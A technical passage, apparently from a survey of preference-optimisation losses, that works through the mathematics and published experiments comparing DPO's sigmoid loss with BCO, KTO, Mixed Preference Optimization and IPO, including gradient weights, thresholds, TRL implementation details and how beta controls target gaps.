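| Sigmoid loss | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| BCO loss, δ = 0 | 1.229 | 1.186 |
| BCO loss, δ at own midpoint | 1.179 | 1.179 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 2.02 | 0.48 |

Policy B has moved probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, as a developer would want. Policy A has cut the chosen response to a tenth of its original probability and almost eliminated the rejected one. It assigns 95% probability to a response that no annotator rated. Both policies have widened the difference between the log-ratios by 4.38 nats, so they have the same sigmoid loss, even though policy A's KL divergence from the reference model is four times policy B's.

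With δ at zero, BCO gives policy B a lower loss than policy A, but only by 0.043. Policy B's average reward for the pair is −0.161, which is closer to zero than policy A's −0.449. When δ is set to each policy's own average reward instead, the difference in loss disappears.

A shared threshold δ can even reverse which policy has the lower BCO loss. The two midpoints are equally far from −0.305, so policy A has the lower loss whenever δ is below that value. If the other pairs in the dataset pull δ down to −0.449, the loss is 1.179 for policy A and 1.200 for policy B. Such values of δ are realistic. The average rewards on the model card of zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora, −0.86 and −1.53, have a midpoint of about −1.2, though that run used the sigmoid loss. BCO pulls a pair's midpoint toward δ, which keeps the policy near the reference only while δ stays near zero.

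### How the gradients differ

In the gradient of the sigmoid loss, both responses share a single weight that depends on the gap. BCO gives each response its own. If δ counts as a constant, the gradient for one pair is

∇loss = −β · ( w_c · ∇log π(chosen) − w_r · ∇log π(rejected) )

where w_c = σ(δ − r_chosen) and w_r = σ(r_rejected − δ)

Each weight is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label for that response. If a chosen response's reward is far below the threshold, the gradient pushes that reward up strongly, even if the rejected response's reward is lower still. When all rewards and δ are zero, both weights are 0.5, the same as the sigmoid loss's weight, so the two losses start with the same gradient and diverge as the rewards change.

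| | Sigmoid weight, both responses | BCO weight on chosen, δ = 0 | BCO weight on rejected, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Policy B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

For policy A, BCO pushes the chosen response up about 1.6 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, which can stop likelihood displacement. In the previous section's example of overlapping gradients, a small step under the sigmoid loss changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to 1 − 1.5, so it falls whatever the shared weight. Under BCO, the change is proportional to w_c − 1.5 · w_r. This is negative at the start, when both weights are 0.5, but with policy A's weights it is 0.557 − 0.508 = +0.049, so the chosen response has begun to regain probability.

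The recovery depends on δ. If δ has fallen with the rewards to −0.449, both weights are 0.45 and the chosen response's probability keeps falling. Even with δ at zero, BCO corrects displacement only after some has occurred, because the weights must first differ.

BCO also trains on well-ranked pairs for longer, consistent with its wider target gap. At a gap of 4, with δ at the midpoint, both of its weights are 0.12, while the sigmoid loss's weight is 0.02. The relative difference is small for badly misranked pairs. At a gap of −4, the weights are 0.88 for BCO and 0.98 for the sigmoid loss.

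### The threshold in TRL

Hugging Face's TRL library offers BCO both as the "bco_pair" option in its DPO trainer and as a separate BCO trainer. The documentation for "bco_pair" describes the classifier and its labels but does not specify how the code computes δ or whether gradients pass through it. The *BCO Trainer* reference for an older release describes delta as "the moving average of all implicit rewards", which for paired data matches the definition in the paper.

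Whether gradients pass through δ affects how the loss responds when chosen and rejected rewards fall together. Suppose δ is the exact average of the current batch. Adding the same amount to every reward then changes δ by that amount and leaves the loss unchanged. If the software differentiates through δ, the gradient therefore doesn't push the overall reward level up or down. If it treats δ as a constant, the gradient does push on that level, by the difference between the average weight on chosen responses and the average weight on rejected ones. For a single pair with δ at its midpoint, the choice makes no difference because the loss is at its minimum with respect to δ.

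A moving average δ that is held constant in each step should resist sudden falls in the rewards but not slow ones. For the worked pair with δ at its midpoint of −0.15, both weights are 0.41. If both rewards drop by 0.5 before δ has moved, the weight on the chosen response rises to 0.54 and the weight on the rejected one falls to 0.30, which pushes the pair back up. Once δ reaches −0.65, both weights return to 0.41 and the upward push disappears. The strength of this effect therefore depends on how quickly old batches lose their influence on the average. A developer who relies on BCO to hold up the chosen responses should check the installed code for that rate and for whether δ is held constant in each step.

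Hugging Face's separate trainer, which the library classes as experimental, takes unpaired data, so the two groups of ratings can come from different prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-up ratings come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down ratings mostly from coding prompts. The two averages then run over different sets of prompts, but the bound on the sigmoid loss requires them to run over the same set. A policy could also lower the loss by treating all answers to coding prompts as bad.

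The first version of the paper addresses this with "underlying distribution matching", which the abstract of the revised version does not mention. The procedure in the separate trainer has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A small classifier, fitted by default on 1,024 prompts, estimates the probability p that a prompt comes from the thumbs-up group.
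3. The loss multiplies each thumbs-down term by p/(1 − p), with a default minimum of 0.5 and maximum of 10.

A thumbs-down on a writing prompt with p = 0.8 has a weight of 4. For a coding prompt with p = 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, so the weight is set to the minimum of 0.5. This weighting brings the mix of prompts in the thumbs-down group closer to the mix in the thumbs-up group. The correction assumes that the two groups differ only in their mix of prompts. Paired data do not need it because every prompt has one chosen and one rejected response.

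Unpaired data can also make the definition of δ ambiguous. Jung and colleagues average the rewards of positively and negatively rated responses separately, then set δ halfway between the two averages. A single average over all responses would give more weight to the larger group. In HelpSteer2, one of their datasets, 38.65% of the ratings were positive after preprocessing. If the average reward were 0.2 for the positive group and −0.5 for the negative group, the halfway point would be −0.15, but the average over all responses would be −0.23.

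### The contrast with KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed an earlier method for training on single ratings, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), in 2024. It is based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. Like BCO, KTO compares each implicit reward, r, with a reference point, z. Apart from a weighting factor, its loss is 1 − σ(r − z) for a response with a positive rating and 1 − σ(z − r) for one with a negative rating. The main difference is that KTO's loss has no logarithm, so it cannot exceed 1 before weighting, while BCO's grows without limit as the reward moves further to the wrong side of the reference point.

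The table shows how strongly each loss raises the probability of a response with a positive rating. Leaving out β and KTO's weighting factor, this strength is σ(δ − r) in BCO and σ(r − z) · σ(z − r) in KTO.

| Reward minus threshold | BCO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

KTO's gradient is largest for responses whose reward is near its reference point, and almost zero for those whose reward strongly contradicts their rating. This helps when the rating is wrong, because the policy isn't pushed far to fit it. When the rating is right, however, KTO barely corrects the policy's worst errors, while BCO continues to correct them.

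The thresholds also behave differently. According to Jung and colleagues, KTO clips its reference point z at zero, whereas δ can be negative. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, z fell to zero early and stayed there. KTO then differs from a plain classifier with δ = 0 only by the extra factor in its gradient, and in their runs both methods settled at a similarly low forward KL. The fixed zero threshold is a plausible reason for that similarity, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of KTO's weaker gradients.

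## Experiments that compare and combine the two losses

A moving threshold gives BCO much of the sigmoid loss's freedom, so the two losses should produce similar models from the same pairs. Jung and colleagues tested this on four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### BCO against DPO

Jung and colleagues first trained each model on the chosen responses with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for three epochs (full passes over the data). They then trained it further with DPO, KTO, BCO with a moving threshold, or BCO with the threshold fixed at zero. All four methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate. Two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, consist of pairs. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against the chosen responses in the test set, and the win rates are averages over three random seeds.

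On these pairs, BCO and DPO had similar win rates in most settings. BCO had higher win rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, but the differences were not statistically significant. With the threshold fixed at zero, the classifier did worse than DPO but beat SFT alone every time. The moving threshold brought the results closer to DPO's, as the algebra in the previous section suggests.

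Length may account for part of these differences. Jung and colleagues measured answer length for the two 3B models, and on both datasets BCO produced the longest answers, followed by DPO. For Llama-3.2-3B on Capybara, the averages were 417 tokens for BCO, 387 for DPO and 324 for the zero threshold. They note that win rates rose roughly in line with length. They instructed GPT-4o to ignore length when judging, but language model judges often favour longer answers anyway.

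The third dataset, HelpSteer2, gives two responses to each prompt and a helpfulness score for each response. Here BCO beat DPO on all four models, but the two methods used different labels. For DPO, Jung and colleagues labelled the higher-scoring response as chosen and dropped ties. For BCO, they gave a thumbs-up to responses with the maximum score of 4 and a thumbs-down to the rest.

According to the published counts, about 5,580 of the 14,442 responses in the 7,221 pairs have a thumbs-up. Without ties, no pair can contain two scores of 4, so about 77% of the pairs have one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. In those pairs, the two methods agree on which response is better. In the other 23%, both responses have a thumbs-down. If their scores are 3 and 1, DPO trains the model to prefer the first response, while BCO classifies both as bad.

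BCO's lead on HelpSteer2 could therefore come from the loss, from the information about absolute quality in its labels, or from the extra copies of thumbs-up responses that Jung and colleagues added to balance the two groups. Running the BCO pair loss on DPO's pairs would separate these explanations. Both methods also used the same β, at which BCO trains towards a wider reward gap than DPO does, so a fair comparison would also include DPO at β = 0.05.

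Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to train two models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, and scored them on three public benchmarks. MT-Bench scores are a judge's marks out of 10. The other two benchmarks report win rates in per cent, and the AlpacaEval win rate is corrected for response length.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
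| with DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| with BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| with DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| with BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scores higher than DPO in five of the six comparisons, but only its 2.6-point lead on AlpacaEval for Llama is clear, with standard deviations across seeds below 0.5. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend about two points either way and overlap for both models. DPO's small lead on AlpacaEval for Qwen is within the noise, and DPO barely changed any of Qwen's scores.

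### Mixed Preference Optimization

Developers can also use both losses at once. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the combination known under the name Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO). They worked with InternVL2-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. After DPO on a large preference dataset, they found, such models could fall into repetition instead of reasoning their way to an answer. Their remedy was to train on

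MPO loss = 0.8 · sigmoid loss + 0.2 · BCO pair loss + 1.0 · SFT term

The SFT term is the negative log-probability of the chosen response divided by its number of tokens, so minimising it raises that response's probability directly. β was 0.1.

About 2.5 million of the roughly 3 million pairs in the full dataset come from questions with a known answer. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions per question from the InternVL2 models and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. The chosen solution in these pairs is therefore correct, not merely better than the rejected one, and this suits BCO's shared threshold.

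The comparison of losses used training pairs from a single source, M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images. The table gives accuracy when the model answers directly and when it reasons step by step first.

| Training | Direct (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (InternVL2-8B) | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Sigmoid loss (DPO) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
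| Sigmoid + BCO | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Sigmoid + SFT | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| BCO + SFT | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Sigmoid + BCO + SFT (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| TR-DPO (moving reference model) | 75.9 | 66.8 |
| ORPO (no reference model) | 66.6 | 73.9 |

Training with DPO alone raised accuracy a great deal, but the model did worse when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. BCO alone did not have this problem. It beat DPO by 2.3 points on direct answers and 5.7 on step-by-step answers, and had the highest accuracy on both among the nine preference losses that Wang and colleagues tried without an SFT term.

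Much of DPO's deficit probably comes from broken output. Wang and colleagues found that 16.4% of the DPO model's responses were gibberish or repetition with no readable answer, against 0.4% for DPO with the SFT term and 0.3% for MPO. If the 16.4% comes from the same step-by-step test and every such response counted as wrong, the DPO model was right on 87% of the questions it answered, compared with 79% for MPO. This comparison favours DPO if its output broke down mostly on hard questions, but it gives no evidence that DPO made the reasoning itself worse. Wang and colleagues give no failure rate for BCO alone, so it is unclear whether BCO prevents the breakdown by itself.

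The learning rate may have contributed. All the methods ran at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate that Jung and colleagues used on UltraFeedback and Capybara. When Wang and colleagues varied the rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave only a moderate improvement and 5 × 10⁻⁵ caused a sharp drop. They did not tune it separately for each loss, so DPO might have done better at a lower rate.

The last two rows of the table concern the reference model. TR-DPO, which replaces the reference model with a newer one every few steps, had the largest fall from direct to step-by-step accuracy, 9.1 points. ORPO, which has no reference model but includes an SFT term, did better than SFT alone but worse than the other combinations with an SFT term. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reference model is crucial and should stay frozen. The TR-DPO result supports keeping it frozen, though only for training without an SFT term. The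 ORPO result is weaker evidence that a reference model is crucial, because ORPO also uses a different measure of preference.

### What BCO adds once the SFT term is present

On step-by-step accuracy, BCO and the SFT term look like substitutes. Adding BCO to the sigmoid loss raises accuracy by 5.8 points, adding the SFT term instead raises it by 6.2, and adding both raises it by only 6.4. When the SFT term is already in place, BCO adds 0.2 points on step-by-step answers and 1.3 on direct ones.

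Differences this small are hard to trust. Wang and colleagues report one accuracy per method, without error bars, and a difference of 0.2 points would be five questions in a test of 2,500. They also chose MPO's weights by comparing several settings on M3CoT, which usually makes the best setting look slightly better than it is. The settings varied the split between the sigmoid and BCO losses and the weight of the SFT term.

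The case for BCO is stronger without the SFT term, and one control supports it. Wang and colleagues also mixed the sigmoid loss with cDPO, a version of the sigmoid loss that allows for wrong labels. This mixture gave a step-by-step accuracy of 67.1%, lower than with either loss alone, so the gain from adding BCO does not come simply from mixing two losses. Adding the SFT term to the mixture raised accuracy to 78.4%, almost as high as with MPO.

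In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained three models on the full dataset, all with the SFT term, and evaluated them on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Sigmoid + SFT | BCO + SFT | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT (reasoning) | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 23.4 | 18.8 | 25.7 |
| MMVet (general questions) | 58.3 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
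| LLaVA-Bench (general questions) | 74.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 |
| POPE (hallucination) | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| CRPE (hallucination) | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| MMHalBench (hallucination) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe MPO as best overall. It scores higher than the sigmoid loss with SFT on five benchmarks and lower on three. On M3CoT, the benchmark used to choose its loss weights, it scores 1.2 points lower. Its clearest advantage in reasoning is 2.3 points on MathVision. BCO with SFT scored 18.8 there, below the untrained model's 20.4, so the advantage would have to come from combining the losses rather than from BCO alone. These results are consistent with a small benefit from BCO or none.

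The preference losses together have a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the chosen responses alone, its accuracy on M3CoT when reasoning step by step was 67.8%, compared with 79.2% with MPO.

### The three gradients compared

MPO's weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 suggest that the SFT term has the most influence. At the start of training it has the least. All three terms push up the log-probability of the chosen response, so their strengths can be compared through the coefficient that each puts on its gradient, ∇log π(chosen). At the start every sigmoid weight is 0.5. For a chosen response of 300 tokens, the average among the pairs with known answers, the coefficients are:

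- sigmoid loss: 0.8 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.04
- BCO pair loss: 0.2 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.01
- SFT term: 1.0 / 300 = 0.0033

The sigmoid loss's weight in the gradient starts at twelve times the SFT term's. It shrinks as the reward gap widens, as does BCO's, while the SFT coefficient stays constant. The next table assumes that δ lies midway between the pair's two rewards.

| Reward gap | Sigmoid | BCO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
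| 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0054 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0033 |

The SFT term becomes the largest of the three at a gap of about 3.2, and exceeds the other two together at about 4.2. At a gap of 6 it is nearly three times their sum. The BCO term overtakes the sigmoid term at a gap of about 3.1, although its weight in the mixture is a quarter as large. At β = 0.1, a gap of 4.2 means the two log-ratios differ by 42 nats, or 0.14 nats per token over 300 tokens. Zephyr-7B-beta averaged a gap of 3.80 on held-out pairs, so gaps of this size do occur. On a badly misranked pair, the sigmoid and BCO coefficients approach 0.08 and 0.02, so the SFT term is the largest only where the ranking is already right.

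Because of this timing, the SFT term may at first do little to stop the chosen response from losing probability. In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, where the sigmoid loss made that response less likely, MPO's initial coefficients make the change in its log-probability proportional to 0.0533 − 1.5 · 0.05 = −0.022, compared with −0.025 without the SFT term. Once the gap passes about 3.2, the change becomes positive and the SFT term can restore the lost probability.

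The balance also depends on response length, because only the SFT term is divided by it. The shortest chosen response with a known answer has 32 tokens, which gives an SFT coefficient of 0.031, close to the sigmoid loss's 0.04. The longest has 2,018 tokens, which gives a coefficient of 0.0005. MPO therefore gives long chains of reasoning the least direct support per response, even though they have the most room for repetition.

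For the remaining roughly 750,000 pairs, Wang and colleagues cut a response in half and had the model complete the first half again without the image. The original is the chosen response and the new version is the rejected one, so both begin with the same text. The sigmoid loss's gradients for this shared text cancel exactly, and BCO's cancel unless its two weights differ. The SFT term always raises the shared text's probability, so it is the main influence on the first half of each chosen response.

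Hugging Face's documentation for its DPO trainer uses MPO as an example of combining losses, with the same three weights. It describes the "sft" option only as the negative log-likelihood loss. A developer who copies the weights should check that the installed version averages this loss over tokens, because summing it over 300 tokens would make the SFT term 300 times as strong as averaging would.

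### Later use of the recipe

The InternVL developers kept MPO for their next generation of models. *InternVL3* (2025) compares seven model sizes before and after an MPO stage by their average score on seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Model size | Before MPO | After MPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | 0.5 |
| 2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | 1.7 |
| 8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | 2.9 |
| 9B | 41.6 | 43.1 | 1.5 |
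| 14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
| 38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 4.5 |
| 78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | 4.1 |

Every average rose, and the three largest models gained most. Some individual scores fell among the smaller models, including the 2B model's MathVista score, which dropped from 59.0 to 57.0. The rise in averages across all sizes is good evidence that a preference stage of this kind helps, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the BCO term because the baseline had no preference stage.

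The developers of the Skywork models also adopted the recipe. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describes an MPO stage before reinforcement learning, with the sigmoid loss for preference and BCO for quality, and reports much less overthinking and repetitive reasoning. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings, but the SFT term could be responsible here too. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports that a model's MathVista score rose from 69.2% to 73.5% after MPO on preference data built with a new reward model. The report attributes the gain to the reward model and doesn't test other losses on the same data.

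### Independent comparisons

Independent research groups have rarely tested BCO directly against DPO. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, included BCO as a baseline when they trained models to write like a particular user. They treated the user's own texts as thumbs-up and other people's as thumbs-down. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

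| Task | SFT on the user's texts | DPO-based method | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.373 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.315 |
| Topic writing | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.269 | 0.272 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.507 |

BCO beat KTO on every task, in line with the results of Jung and colleagues, but lost to the DPO-based method and even to plain SFT. The likely cause is the data, because the classifier learns to treat another user's headline as bad even when it is good. The DPO-based method drew its rejected responses from the model instead, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss. The results are still a reason for caution about using BCO when a thumbs-down does not mean that a response is poor.

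Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, which leaves out BCO but includes similar losses. They tuned eight losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Four of these (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise and score each response separately. With β added, ASFT has the same form as BCO with the threshold at zero, except that it uses the odds of producing a response instead of the response's log-ratio.

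Many published advantages of one loss over another disappeared after tuning, but the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses remained. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise losses had Arena-Hard win rates of 19.0% to 21.5%, and the pointwise losses had 13.5% to 17.3%. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B. Results were mixed on Llama 3.2 3B, and nearly all the losses scored above 90% on a simple summarisation task.

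Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste model capacity. Once a model has ranked a pair correctly, a pointwise loss keeps shifting the overall level of the scores for that prompt, while a pairwise loss does not depend on that level. They argue that this matters at intermediate difficulty, where a model has enough capacity to shift the levels but not enough to also learn the harder pairs.

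BCO is pointwise, but its moving threshold brings it closer to the pairwise losses, so on this account it should recover part of what a zero threshold loses. The UltraFeedback results of Jung and colleagues are consistent with this, but a direct test would require tuning BCO as thoroughly as the other eight losses.

Like MPO, Cal-DPO combines a pairwise loss with pointwise terms, adding fixed targets for each response's log-ratio to a sigmoid loss. With the 8B model, it scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.0% for DPO. Adding a pointwise term can evidently hurt performance, but MPO may not have this problem because Cal-DPO's targets are much stricter than BCO's threshold.

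In a separate experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the SFT term by using ORPO's preference loss to train a model that had already had SFT. Putting ORPO's usual SFT term back into the loss cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 24.1% to 13.4%, whereas the same kind of term helped in MPO. The two setups differ in the term's relative strength and in the data. ORPO averages both parts of its loss over tokens, and they start out at similar strength, while MPO's SFT term begins at a fifteenth of the combined push from the other two terms. MPO's chosen responses also came from the InternVL2 models themselves. Neither group varied these factors separately, so MPO's weights may not suit ordinary chat preferences. With β tuned, and after a separate SFT stage, ORPO scored 20.9% on Arena-Hard, slightly above DPO. ORPO uses no reference model, so this result counts against the view that one is necessary.

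## What beta controls in each loss

In both the sigmoid loss and the BCO pair loss, β determines where the loss is lowest and scales the gradient that moves the policy there. The same value of β puts the minimum in a different place in each loss. In a short training run, β's effect on the gradient can matter more than its effect on the minimum.

### The exact optimum

Because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), the odds between two responses change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). For two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, this gives:

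| β | Probability of the better response | Difference in log-ratios (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.69 |

The KL divergence cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats here, because the reference model already gives the better response half the probability. Real responses have much lower probabilities under the reference model. If the better response had a reference probability of one in a million, the optimum at β = 0.1 would raise it to only 0.02, with a KL of 0.19 nats. Halving β to 0.05 would raise it to 0.998, with a KL of 13.8 nats. A small change in β can have a large effect on drift, and the value of β at which the jump occurs depends on the rewards and the reference probabilities.

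The objective does guarantee a limit. The reference model pays no penalty, so the optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference does, which means that

KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) ≤ (average reward of π_opt − average reward of π_ref) / β

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the reference model at β = 0.1 is at most 10 nats. This limit holds only if the rewards stay within that range, and DPO has to infer its rewards from labels.

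### Target gaps under noisy labels

Suppose annotators prefer one response of a pair with probability p. Let h be the log-ratio gap, the log-ratio of that response minus the log-ratio of the other. The average sigmoid loss over many labels is

−p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh)

It is lowest where σ(βh) = p, which gives

h = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

| p | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
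|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 nats | 4.1 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 46 | 460 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At β = 1, the policy would multiply the odds between the two responses by the annotators' odds, which are 9 to 1 when p is 0.9. With a smaller β, the factor is those odds raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 it is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. At the minimum, the reward gap is 2.2 and the loss is 0.325 for every β, so it is impossible to tell from either number which of these policies a run has produced.

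In the BCO pair loss, each response has its own target. Let q be the share of a response's appearances in which it has the label 1, and ℓ its log-ratio. If δ is fixed, the average loss on that response is

−q · log σ(βℓ − δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(δ − βℓ)

which is lowest at

ℓ = ( δ + logit(q) ) / β

With δ = 0 and β = 0.1, a response chosen 90% of the time has a target of +22 nats, and one chosen 10% of the time has a target of −22. The gap of 44 nats is again twice the sigmoid loss's target. A response's share q also depends on what it is compared with. If a response is compared equally often with a weak alternative, over which it is chosen 90% of the time, and an equal one, over which it is chosen 50% of the time, it has q = 0.7 and a target of 8.5 nats.

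This formula assumes that the policy can set every log-ratio independently. It ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, which can matter a great deal. If there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, neither log-ratio can exceed 0.69 nats. With δ fixed at zero, the less popular response's log-ratio can still fall to −22 nats, but the gap between the two log-ratios ends near 22.7 nats instead of 44. If δ can move, it can settle at about −2.1, with the less popular response's log-ratio at −43 nats and the gap back at 44.

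### When every label agrees

As p approaches 1, logit(p) grows without limit, so the target does too for every positive β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based their criticism of DPO on this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the KL penalty. The limit on KL from the start of this section no longer helps, because it depends on the reward gain, which is now unbounded.

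Few preferences are unanimous across all labellers, but a small sample of labels will often agree. If the true probability that a labeller favours the better response is 0.8, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed p is always 0 or 1.

RLHF fits its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry formula, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty can then still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks the protection that an underfitted one could provide.

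Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three possible responses, a, b and c, and three labels: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO ended with almost all the probability on a at every penalty strength they tried. The policy had only three parameters, and the optimiser could move each by roughly 0.01 per step over 18,000 steps, enough in principle to shift the log-probabilities by more than 100 nats. The experiment therefore confirms where the loss eventually leads, but not how quickly a language model gets there. They mention early stopping as a further form of regularisation.

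A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can partly substitute for repeated labels on one pair. The gap therefore probably grows more slowly until the model begins to memorise individual pairs.

Another of their tests was meant to show that DPO drives a response's probability to zero if that response never wins a comparison. The printed dataset contains only comparisons between a and b, which would provide no training signal for c under either loss. The list is probably incomplete, so the three-label test is better evidence.

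### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the logit. In their general objective, the policy maximises some function of its win probability, minus the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the logit as that function gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the win probability itself. Because this cannot exceed 1, the reward is bounded and the KL at the exact optimum is at most 1/β.

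For a labelled pair, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

( h − 1/(2β) )²

so the target gap is 5 nats at β = 0.1. If one of two equally likely responses always wins, IPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum is 1 in both cases. In the three-response test, the gaps between a and b, b and c, and a and c cannot all equal the target, since the third is the sum of the other two. At β = 1 and with a uniform reference model, the least-squares compromise gives the responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

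A drawback of IPO's finite target is that it varies little between strong preferences. With many labels for a pair, the target is (p − 0.5)/β, so at β = 0.1 a response that wins 90% of the time has a target of 4 nats and one that wins 99% has 4.9. The sigmoid loss's targets for the same two cases are much further apart, at 22 and 46 nats. With a single label per pair, IPO gives every pair the same target, however much better the chosen response is, and pushes any pair that exceeds the target back towards it.

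A fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability. In the example in the sigmoid loss section, the reference model favoured the rejected response by 10 nats. At β = 0.1, a policy that met IPO's target would still favour that response by 5 nats, or about 150 to 1. Reversing the order would require β to be below 0.05.

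*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how close either probability stays to its value under the reference model. Keeping the gap between the responses finite is therefore a weaker constraint than keeping the KL divergence from the reference model finite.

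### The path to the target

Training moves the model toward its target by following the gradient. For the sigmoid loss, the coefficient on each pair's gradient is β · σ(−βh), so β appears both as a multiplier and inside the weight σ(−βh).

| Log-ratio gap h | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00067 | 0.0038 |

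The sigmoid loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, each of which compares the policy with the reference model. When training starts, the gradient with respect to this gap is 50 times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.01. By a gap of 10 nats, the gradient at β = 0.5 is close to zero and smaller than the gradient at β = 0.01, which falls by only about a quarter even at 50 nats.

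A simple model shows what this means for a run of limited length. Take one pair that always has the same label, and train with plain gradient descent. Each step widens the gap by k · β · σ(−βh), where k is the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of h. If k stays constant and s is k times the number of steps, then for small steps the gap satisfies

βh + exp(βh) − 1 = β² · s

| Amount of training, s | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
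|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.7 nats | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 17 | 53 | 79 |
| 2,000,000 | 26 | 99 | 528 |

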